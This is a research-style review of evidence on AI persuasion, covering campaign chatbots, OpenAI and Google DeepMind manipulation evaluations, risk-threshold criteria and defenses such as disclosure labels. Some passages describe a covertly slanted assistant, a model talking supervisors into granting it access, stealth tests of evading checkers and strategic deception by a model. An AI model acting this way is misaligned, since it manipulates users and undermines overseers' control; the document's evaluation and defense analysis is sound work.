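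Campaigns that tried chatbots in the 2026 midterm elections had similar response rates. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 text messages, and about 400 people, or 1.7 percent, had a conversation with his chatbot, his campaign told CBS News. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent more than 3 million messages and had more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 percent. Of the people who reply, 10 to 20 percent stay for at least an hour, according to Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm. That is far more time than any advertisement could get, but only about 12 to 24 people stay that long for every 10,000 messages sent.

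### What people think of AI campaigners

People might refuse to talk with campaign chatbots because they dislike machines that campaign. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested this with 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain. Each person named a political issue that mattered to them and read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it. A computer assigned whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them, and whether they would talk with a person or a chatbot. They then answered questions, mostly on seven-point scales.

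People found the campaign's approach less acceptable when it used a chatbot, by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain. Using a chatbot also worsened their opinion of the organization behind the campaign, by 0.55 and 0.48 points, and made them more inclined to avoid future campaigns. Their willingness to take part barely changed (0.02 points in the United States and −0.03 in Britain), and both differences could easily be due to chance. An open attempt to persuade increased people's sense that the campaign threatened their freedom to hold their own opinion, by 0.87 and 0.79 points, and slightly reduced willingness in Britain.

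A campaign that uses chatbots may therefore lose some goodwill without having fewer conversations. In Britain, people who usually avoid political discussion were relatively more open to a chatbot than other people. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group aligned with the Democrats, similarly told CBS News that chatbots may reach voters who don't want to talk to a stranger at the door.

These answers are about an imagined encounter, and people are bad at predicting what they will do. Average willingness to take part was 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, near the middle of the scale, but only 1–2% of people answered real messages. Most people who ignore a campaign's text probably have no strong objection to it and are just busy.

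Hiding the chatbot's identity would not have made it more persuasive either. In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues had the chatbot tell some people it was human and others it was an AI. The difference in effect was 0.00 points right afterwards and 0.018 points five weeks later, too small to distinguish from zero. So the dislike that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured doesn't seem to weaken an argument once a conversation begins.

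### From one conversation to a whole electorate

Fading makes a campaign's small effect on the whole electorate smaller still. Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves people by 10 points, 2 percent of voters talk to it, and a third of the effect remains on election day. The electorate then moves by

10 × 0.02 × 1/3 = 0.07 points.

These figures are close to what the experiments and campaigns have found and, if anything, overstate the campaign's effect. No opinion poll could detect a change this small.

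The calculation changes if the persuader is an assistant that half of all adults already use. The table shows two hypothetical versions. In the first, the assistant argues openly with every user. In the second, it argues covertly and has the effect that Kalla measured, converted to points by assuming a 25-point spread. The second effect needs no reduction for fading because Kalla measured it after eight weeks of use.

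| Persuader | Effect on each person | Share reached | Share that lasts | Effect on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot | 10 points | 2% | 1/3 | 0.07 points |
| Assistant that argues openly | 10 points | 50% | 1/3 | 1.7 points |
| Assistant that argues covertly | 0.85 points | 50% | already included | 0.4 points |

The open version is unrealistic, because users who only wanted help with a spreadsheet would leave for another assistant. The covert version is closer to the evidence, and its effect is still about six times as large as the campaign's. This version would also be much harder to notice, and the assistant could persuade users this way on many subjects at once.

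Even this figure is probably too high for an operator who wants to win an election. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed people in both directions. An operator with a candidate would want to push everyone in the same direction, and many users would already support that candidate. If half did, the effect would fall to about 0.2 points, plus whatever the assistant gained by strengthening their support. That could still decide a very close election without anyone knowing it had.

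These calculations depend most on how often the subject comes up, which no outsider can observe. Kalla's figure might be far too low if an assistant's users asked it about the election every day in the final month, and it would be too high if they never asked.

### Laboratory scores against results in the world

By late 2026 chatbots had beaten experts at persuasion in experiments, and two reviews examined why nothing similar was visible outside the lab. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) says that lab results do not translate into real-world persuasion. He is interested in persuasion partly because it is a rare case in which researchers can compare test scores with what happens in practice, whereas success is hard to define in many of the tasks people hope AI will take over.

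His first piece of evidence is the midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost heavily. He argues that if the advertisements had changed minds late in the campaign, the Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

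This is fairly good evidence that AI video did not win the election, but weak evidence about chatbots. Many of the advertisements altered real photographs or showed scenes too absurd to believe, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, and voters may have found them manipulative. Unlike a chatbot, an advertisement also can't answer a voter's objections. Polls can be wrong by four points for many reasons, so they can't reveal an effect of a tenth of a point. If one person in 25 switched, as in the American election experiment, and everyone who switched then voted, Vector's 35,000 conversations would have changed about 1,400 votes across the country.

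Tadepalli's second piece of evidence is covert influence operations by foreign governments. In its first report on them, OpenAI described five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations failed to find an audience, which fits Felix Simon's view that attention is scarcer than persuasive skill. But OpenAI began publishing these reports in 2024, when models were about as persuasive as ordinary people, and it can describe only the operations it catches.

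Tadepalli's third piece of evidence is what he sees online. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China, and he doubts that they changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but he has no measurements, and people seldom announce that a comment changed their mind.

Like Simon, he attributes the gap mainly to the attention volunteers give the AI. He adds that they may not hold their views strongly and that they trust the AI by default.

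Linch, writing for Forethought, places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, which is lower than the laboratory contests alone would suggest. He gives more weight to his overall impression that real-world effects are small than to the experiments, and describes his uncertainty as moderate.

He also gives reasons to think that experiments understate what models can do. Academic studies lag behind the newest models, and practical and ethical limits keep researchers from getting the best performance out of them. For example, contractors for OpenAI rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from ChangeMyView, while the Zurich team's accounts reached about the 98th percentile on the forum itself. But these figures measure different things. OpenAI's raters judged how persuasive an argument seemed, and Chen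 and colleagues point to research in which such judgments rarely match how persuasive a message is. The Zurich accounts could also invent life stories, which Linch thinks makes them a better test, since anyone who used AI persuasion to cause a catastrophe would lie too.

The two reviews disagree less than they seem to, because they define persuasion differently. Tadepalli writes about directly communicating information and opinions, while Linch also includes capturing attention. Under Linch's definition, a model that nobody listens to is a poor persuader, so its small effect in the world is good evidence about its ability. Under Tadepalli's, the small effect shows mainly that few people have started a conversation with the model. Tadepalli's definition is more useful for testing what a model could do inside a popular assistant, because the assistant already has people's attention.

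### Slow adoption and poor detection

There may also be no visible effects because few people have seriously tried to use AI for persuasion, or because nobody noticed when they did. There is some evidence for both explanations.

Campaigns were "still very much in the experimental stage" with chatbots in 2026, according to Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work in Republican politics and at Facebook. The chatbots they used were also quite different from those in experiments. Convos.ai, a company that supplies them, restricts its chatbot to material that the campaign provides, so it can't draw on everything the underlying model knows. Vector's system checks each answer with a second AI before sending it, which slows the replies. The firm also trains its chatbot in deep canvassing, which did worse than a plain instruction to persuade in tests by Hackenburg and colleagues. Speed and a large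 supply of facts gave AI its lead in experiments. These campaigns gave up much of both, with good reason, because a chatbot that invents a fact can embarrass a candidate.

Campaigns can adopt AI quickly once they are interested. Erika Fowler of the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, told CNA that spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million in 2026. Cheap chatbots could spread as quickly, but campaigns would still have trouble reaching voters. If ten campaigns text the same voter, she will probably answer a smaller share of the texts, and the response rate may fall below 1 percent.

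The case for poor detection is harder to assess, because undetected persuasion leaves no record. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told CNA that officials may have quietly stopped some attempts to influence the midterms, that others may come to light only much later, and that the people targeted have little reason to publicize the attempts. Researchers also depend on social media companies for data, and private messaging apps are even harder to study. The United States government cut back its election protection teams in 2025, so fewer people were looking for such attempts.

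The operations that investigators found in 2026 reached few voters. Three groups of accounts linked to China drew attention mainly from their own circles, according to Graphika, a firm that analyzes social networks. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts, 150,000 posts and 1,000 automated accounts to promote the posts, and targeted the American, Israeli and French elections at once. An operation linked to Iran published about 100 articles under false names, most of them about relations between Iran and the United States rather than the midterms. These operations may be an unrepresentative sample, because successful ones might stay hidden. But an operation large enough to change a national election would need to reach millions of people, which is difficult to do without leaving traces.

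Undetected influence is more plausible for an assistant that people already use, because nobody needs to create fake accounts or send unwanted messages, and each conversation is private. The midterms provide almost no evidence of this, because vote totals, polls and investigations of fake accounts can't reveal a slight slant in answers to millions of separate questions. The companies that could look for such a slant also run the assistants.

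## How current evidence compares with the thresholds for catastrophic harm

A capability threshold works only if the developer can test whether a model has reached it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published tests of persuasive ability, but the tests measure quite different things.

### OpenAI's tests in 2024 and 2025

While OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk, it rated each major model on a four-level scale from Low to Critical. It rated GPT-4o Medium in August 2024 because the model's written arguments were more persuasive than human ones in three of twelve comparisons. On average, the model's arguments were no more persuasive, and a spoken conversation with GPT-4o changed people's opinions only about 65 percent as much as a conversation with a person.

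OpenAI then added tests that were easier to run. In one, a model replied to old posts from the forum ChangeMyView, human raters scored how persuasive each reply was, and OpenAI calculated how often the model outscored a random human reply from the forum. By early 2025 the company's best models did so about 80 to 90 percent of the time. OpenAI regarded anything above 95 percent as clearly superhuman. But a random forum reply may be one hurried sentence, so even a score of 95 percent would not show that a model could beat a skilled debater.

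In a test called MakeMePay, one model played a con artist and tried to get money from a second model, which had an imaginary $100. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, got a payment more often than earlier models, partly by asking for only a few dollars. The test is quick and harms nobody, but the second model loses no real money when it pays, so the results are a poor guide to how many people would pay.

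OpenAI rated all of these models Medium, which allowed it to release them. No model had reached High when the company dropped the persuasion category in April 2025.

On OpenAI's former persuasion scale, Medium meant roughly as persuasive as typical human work, and models that beat champion debaters in typed conversation are past that level. Nobody can say whether they have reached High, because no experiment can compare a chatbot with a "country-wide change agent". If OpenAI had kept the scale, it would by now have had to add a level between the two or decide whether its newest models were too persuasive to release. The company has not given this as a reason for dropping the category.

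### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

Google DeepMind tests persuasion on people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, its researchers describe nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, published in March 2026. A computer assigned each person to one of three groups of about equal size:

1. The control group had no chatbot. They turned over cards with arguments that favored one side.
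2. The second group talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent information. The researchers call this non-explicit steering.
3. The third group talked with the same model, which had the same kind of goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. The researchers call this explicit steering.

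The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Because the cards were one-sided too, the experiments compare two ways of pushing people in the same direction. They covered three subjects, and after each one people had the chance to act on their new view:

| Subject | What people chose between | What they could do afterwards | Where the chatbots clearly beat the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Supporting or opposing a national policy | Sign a petition, or give away part of a $3 bonus | Beliefs and petitions |
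| Finance | A safe fund and a risky fund, for an imaginary $1,000 | Ask to see an adviser, or invest a $1 bonus | Beliefs and investing the bonus |
| Health | Two food supplements, one stronger but with more side effects | Ask to see an adviser, or swap a bonus for a trial pack | Changing sides, and only with instructions to manipulate |

The amounts are for the American participants. The funds, supplements and charities were all fictitious, which people learned at the end.

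The chatbots clearly increased two of the six actions. They changed what people said more reliably than what people did, even though each action cost at most a few dollars. In health, the chatbot without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a view people already held.

The researchers separate efficacy from propensity. Efficacy is how much a model changes people's beliefs and actions, and propensity is how often it tries manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. To measure propensity, they used an AI judge to search the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. They had tested the judge against 5,401 human labels.

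Gemini used at least one of the manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when not. The additional manipulation made little difference to the outcomes. On public policy, results with and without the instruction did not differ significantly on any outcome. In finance, the chatbot instructed to manipulate did better on one outcome of four.

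Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to change their beliefs or do what the model urged when it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it turned them against a group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. A model might appeal to guilt after its other arguments have failed, in which case guilt would be correlated with failure without causing it.

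A company that scanned its model's replies for manipulative language would therefore learn little about how much the model influences people. The efficacy test, by contrast, counts every change of mind, whether a false promise or a good argument caused it, which is why the researchers call the measure "persuasive efficacy." Google's threshold is about manipulation, but a model could score highly on Google's main test by being informative.

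The results varied widely by subject and country. Gemini did best in finance and worst in health. The researchers suggest that its safety training made it stiff on medical topics, where people found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. The health cards were also more convincing than the others, perhaps because they looked like reviews by ordinary users. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In public policy and health, they were more willing to commit to an action but less likely to harden their views. Persuasion experiments usually test policy topics on British or American volunteers, so they are a weak guide to how a chatbot would affect financial decisions in India.

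A closer test of the threshold would be unethical. The researchers could not let anyone lose their savings or take a harmful drug, so they measured small changes and treated them as signs of larger ones. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026), Google's summary of the work, King cautions that behavior in a controlled laboratory does not necessarily predict behavior in the world. Google plans to add sound, images and video to the research, and is looking for an ethical way to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

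### What Google concluded about Gemini

Google DeepMind had already used an earlier version of this test to decide whether to release Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level for manipulation, or come near the alert threshold that Google sets to flag when a model may be approaching that level.

The decision rested on a study of 610 British participants. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, and 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures but did not differ significantly from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A sample of this size could easily miss a real improvement, because even with 421 people talking to each model, the margin of error for the comparison would be about 7 percentage points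 on a yes-or-no outcome. Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, whether or not it was told to persuade, but saw no evidence that this made it more effective.

The report gives no figure for the manipulation alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far below it Gemini 3 Pro scored. It does include the cyber scores Google used to decide that the model had crossed the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level.

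In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro. The public finding therefore describes a model from November 2025, and persuasive ability can change substantially in a routine update, as it did between the two versions of GPT-4o.

Other developers have begun to test for manipulation alongside more familiar dangers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it with cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists persuasion and manipulation as one of five critical dimensions, along with cyber offense, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. More developers now consider the risk worth testing, but that is not evidence that their models are dangerous.

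Other tests measure how willing models are to attempt persuasion. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried to persuade people nearly every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on plainly harmful ones. In a later round, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse. A refusal protects the public only from people who rely on that company's model, and retraining can remove it if the model's weights are public.

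### Is there a plausible route to severe harm?

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets all five of the company's criteria, the first of which is an identifiable causal path to severe harm. In studies, chatbots have changed opinions, persuaded people to sign petitions, raised small donations and led some people to believe conspiracy theories. These are separate steps on such a path, but no study connects them to thousands of deaths or the loss of a country's freedom.

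Google's safety report shows that the analysis of manipulation is much less developed than the analysis of other dangers. For cyberattacks, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, divided each into stages, and had experts estimate what each stage cost and how much of it AI could automate. For weapons, it built scenarios from case studies and expert surveys. For manipulation, it listed broad kinds of harm, such as economic loss and damage to democracy, and chose areas in which its experts judged severe harm "least remote".

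Critics of the category can reasonably take this as a sign that nobody has found a convincing chain of events from persuasion to catastrophic harm. Its supporters can reply that Google also made no numerical estimate for automated AI research, because the scenarios were too abstract and had no precedent, but still set thresholds for it.

The two sides disagree partly about how much detail to demand before acting. One side would act without knowing exactly how the harm would happen, as a doctor may quarantine a patient before identifying the disease. OpenAI's criterion requires that knowledge, and at present persuasion doesn't meet it.

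### Do the tests track the harm?

Researchers can measure an average change in attitude to within a point or two, but OpenAI's second criterion requires test results to closely track the potential for severe harm. Google's experiments suggest this is difficult. A model's score in finance did not predict its score in health, scores in one country did not predict scores in another, and how often a model used manipulation did not predict how well it worked.

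Supporters of a persuasion threshold can answer that tests for biological weapons risk are also uncertain measures of harm, while a persuasion experiment at least measures an effect on people. Google admits that its tests for weapons knowledge, which include multiple-choice questions, are often "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm". But a developer can check those tests against a trial of laboratory work, and no one can run a comparable trial of a government takeover. Google drew on early results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted laboratory work from a biological threat scenario, some with AI help and some with only the internet.

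Experiments with real people can also be expensive, and Google's needed more than 10,000 participants. Simulated users would cost less, but Google found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with them than with real people. An automated test may therefore exaggerate how much a model manipulates, and it can't show whether the manipulation would work on real people.

### How severe could it be?

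OpenAI's third criterion requires a credible scenario that meets its threshold for severe harm. The scenarios usually proposed involve political power, fraud, or an AI system that persuades its own supervisors.

Concentrated political power is the most researched scenario, but almost all of the research is about democracies. Experiments have measured changes in support for candidates and policies, and the best available estimate for a covert assistant is a shift of less than half a point across the electorate, which would not by itself end free elections. A government that already controls the press, the schools and the only legal chatbot might achieve much more, but no experiment covers that case. Researchers could hardly work freely there, and fear would make survey answers unreliable. Google's researchers accept that experiments on individual conversations only partly address the manipulation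 of whole groups and societies.

Fraud is easier to compare with OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. A scam would need 200 million victims to cause $200 billion in losses at $1,000 each, or 20 million at $10,000 each. A single operation could hardly reach that total before banks noticed, but thousands of separate operations using the same model might over several years. The finance experiments are the closest evidence, since the chatbots did best there, but participants were dividing imaginary money and risking only a dollar. In the quiz with money at stake, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often misled people into answers that lost them money. We can't tell from either result how many people would empty their bank accounts for a scammer.

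An AI system that persuades its supervisors could do severe damage without changing public opinion. A test average means little here, because one success may be enough. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of talking any one employee into giving it access it should not have, and 20 employees can each grant it alone. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If the company divides them into ten pairs and requires both members of a pair to agree, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.05²)¹⁰, or about 2.5 percent. Requiring two approvals would reduce the risk more than a large improvement in each person's resistance. The 2.5 percent figure would be too low if the model persuaded one member of a pair and that person then persuaded the other, which is how people often come to agree at work.

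Almost nobody has measured whether a model could win its supervisors' agreement. Google gives its models stealth tests, such as breaking a rule without an automated checker noticing, and Gemini 3 Pro passed one of four. Outside testers also found that it deceived strategically in certain limited circumstances. These tests measure whether a model can avoid its supervisors' attention, but the ability to win their agreement is probably more important if staff come to rely on the model's advice.

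### Is any of it new?

Persuasion probably meets OpenAI's fourth criterion best, because chatbots have made private conversations far cheaper than they were in 2021. Some experiments support this better than others. Google's comparison with cards shows that its chatbots have an advantage over short printed arguments, but a campaign in 2021 also had call centers, volunteers and television. The 2026 contest with canvassers and elite debaters is the better comparison. The chatbots won in typed conversation, mostly because of their speed.

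Skeptics reply that a harm isn't new just because one part of it has become cheaper. A campaign still has to pay to reach voters, and a scammer still needs a way to receive money without the police tracing it. The evidence supports this objection better for election campaigns, where the cost of reaching voters is well documented, than for fraud. Fraudsters already contact huge numbers of people and need only a few to answer, and a chatbot could do the work of the people they have had to employ to keep the conversations going.

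### Can people defend themselves?

The fifth criterion is that a harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion rarely does immediate damage, so the question is whether its harms can be remedied. Most effects on political opinion fade within months, and corrections reversed the conspiracy beliefs that researchers had induced. Two experiments from the summer of 2026 add evidence about protecting people before they encounter persuasion.

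Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, reports an experiment from the last week of July that tested whether this information protects people. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults each talked with a version of GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policies, chosen because chatbots had been especially persuasive on them before. The chatbot was instructed to argue from facts and hide its purpose. A computer assigned each person to see no notice, a label based on the EU's design for AI-generated content, or that label with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to conceal its goal.

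People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position, compared with 13.1 for those who saw the label and 6.3 for those who also saw the instructions. The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. In every group, 98 or 99 percent said they had been talking to an AI, and nearly 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered one.

The notice may have protected people better than it appears from these figures. The experiment had no group that skipped the persuasion, so part of each change may have happened without the chatbot. If people would have moved 2 points anyway, the notice reduced the chatbot's effect from 10.6 to 4.3 points, a fall of about 60 percent.

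The second defense is a short lesson in how chatbots work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some people a one-paragraph warning that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue. The warning didn't mention what the chatbot in the experiment would do. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, it reduced the chatbot's effect on people's views by 48 percent, with an interval from 37 to 60 percent. It did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would argue for added almost no protection.

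| What people saw | Change in persuasion, in points | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | +0.1 | −2.0 to 2.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | −6.8 | −9.2 to −4.4 |
| Literacy warning, conversations about housing | −1.8 | −2.9 to −0.7 |
| Literacy warning, 15 political topics | −3.2 | −6.5 to 0.0 |
| The same warning and the chatbot's side | −3.5 | −6.9 to −0.1 |

In the first two rows, the comparison group is people who saw no notice. In the others, it is people who saw no warning. The interval for the label is 90 percent, and the rest are 95 percent.

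The reductions from the literacy warning look smaller in points partly because the chatbots in those experiments persuaded people less to begin with. Orchinik and Rand's paper had not gone through peer review when they released it in September 2026.

Labeling ordinary AI-written text works no better than labeling chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2026 study by Gallegos and colleagues, which found that labeling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Labels may still help in a news feed, where readers often can't tell what a machine wrote. But in political conversations, knowing that someone has a motive, rather than knowing that they are talking to a machine, seems to protect people.

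This conflicts with an earlier result from Costello and colleagues, who found that warning people an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory made little difference. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. A warning that a chatbot gives only one side should matter most when there is a reasonable other side. People arguing about zoning can think of arguments the chatbot left out, but someone who believes the moon landing was faked has much less to say against an explanation of how the photographs were made. If so, warnings would weaken one-sided political persuasion without much effect on the debunking of false claims, which is what most people would want. Orchinik and Rand did not test warnings on useful persuasion, such as advice to stop smoking.

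People who consider persuasion an ordinary harm can use these results to support Google's argument that society can defend itself, an argument that had little experimental support when Google made it. A general warning can be a paragraph of text that costs nothing, and schools, newspapers or governments could deliver it without the chatbot operator's help.

People who consider AI persuasion a catastrophic danger can argue that these defenses are limited. Views still shifted by 6.3 points after full disclosure, close to the 6.9 points that professional canvassers achieved, although the two studies used different issues and measured the shift differently. Publishing the instructions protects people only if the operator publishes the real ones, and a hostile government would not. Both experiments measured views immediately after one conversation, and people may start to ignore a notice they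 see every day. Supervisors of AI systems already know that a model may have hidden aims, so a general warning would tell them nothing new.

### Results that would change the classification

The strongest evidence for treating persuasion as a more severe danger would be a lasting change in behavior that seriously harms a person's own interests, in people who aren't paid to take part. Researchers can't seriously harm volunteers to test this, but companies already send their own staff fake scam emails to see who clicks. With employees' advance consent, a bank could do the same with phone calls and chats, some from trained human callers and some from an AI, all trying to get a password or a transfer. If the AI succeeded several times as often as the humans, and still did so six months later after staff training, the case for treating large-scale fraud as a severe risk would be much stronger.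 If training closed most of the gap, fraud would look like a problem that banks and police could manage.

A similar exercise could test the people who supervise AI systems. Engineers at an AI company could agree to a period in which their assistant would sometimes argue for access it shouldn't have. The exercise would mainly measure how often at least one person with authority gave in, and how often two did. If the assistant often persuaded two engineers who knew about the exercise, that would justify a tracked threshold even if the same model barely changed public opinion.

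AI companies are best placed to measure slow influence. They often randomly assign users to one of two versions of a model, and they could ask both groups the same political questions three months later. To reliably detect a one-point difference if answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, they would need about 9,800 users in each group, a tiny share of a product's hundreds of millions. A gap that favored one party and grew with use would be strong evidence of the accidental influence that Altman described. If repeated comparisons found no difference, even among people who ask about politics every week, the danger from popular assistants would look much smaller.

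Whether the harm is reversible may depend on whether people stay willing to hear the other side. An experiment could offer participants a free, well-made reply to the chatbot some weeks after it had persuaded them, record how many read it, and ask whether they would support restrictions on the chatbot. So far, misled people have accepted corrections that researchers showed them. Mowshowitz's argument for a threshold depends on people refusing to hear the other side. It lacks evidence for this, which the experiment would provide if many participants refused.
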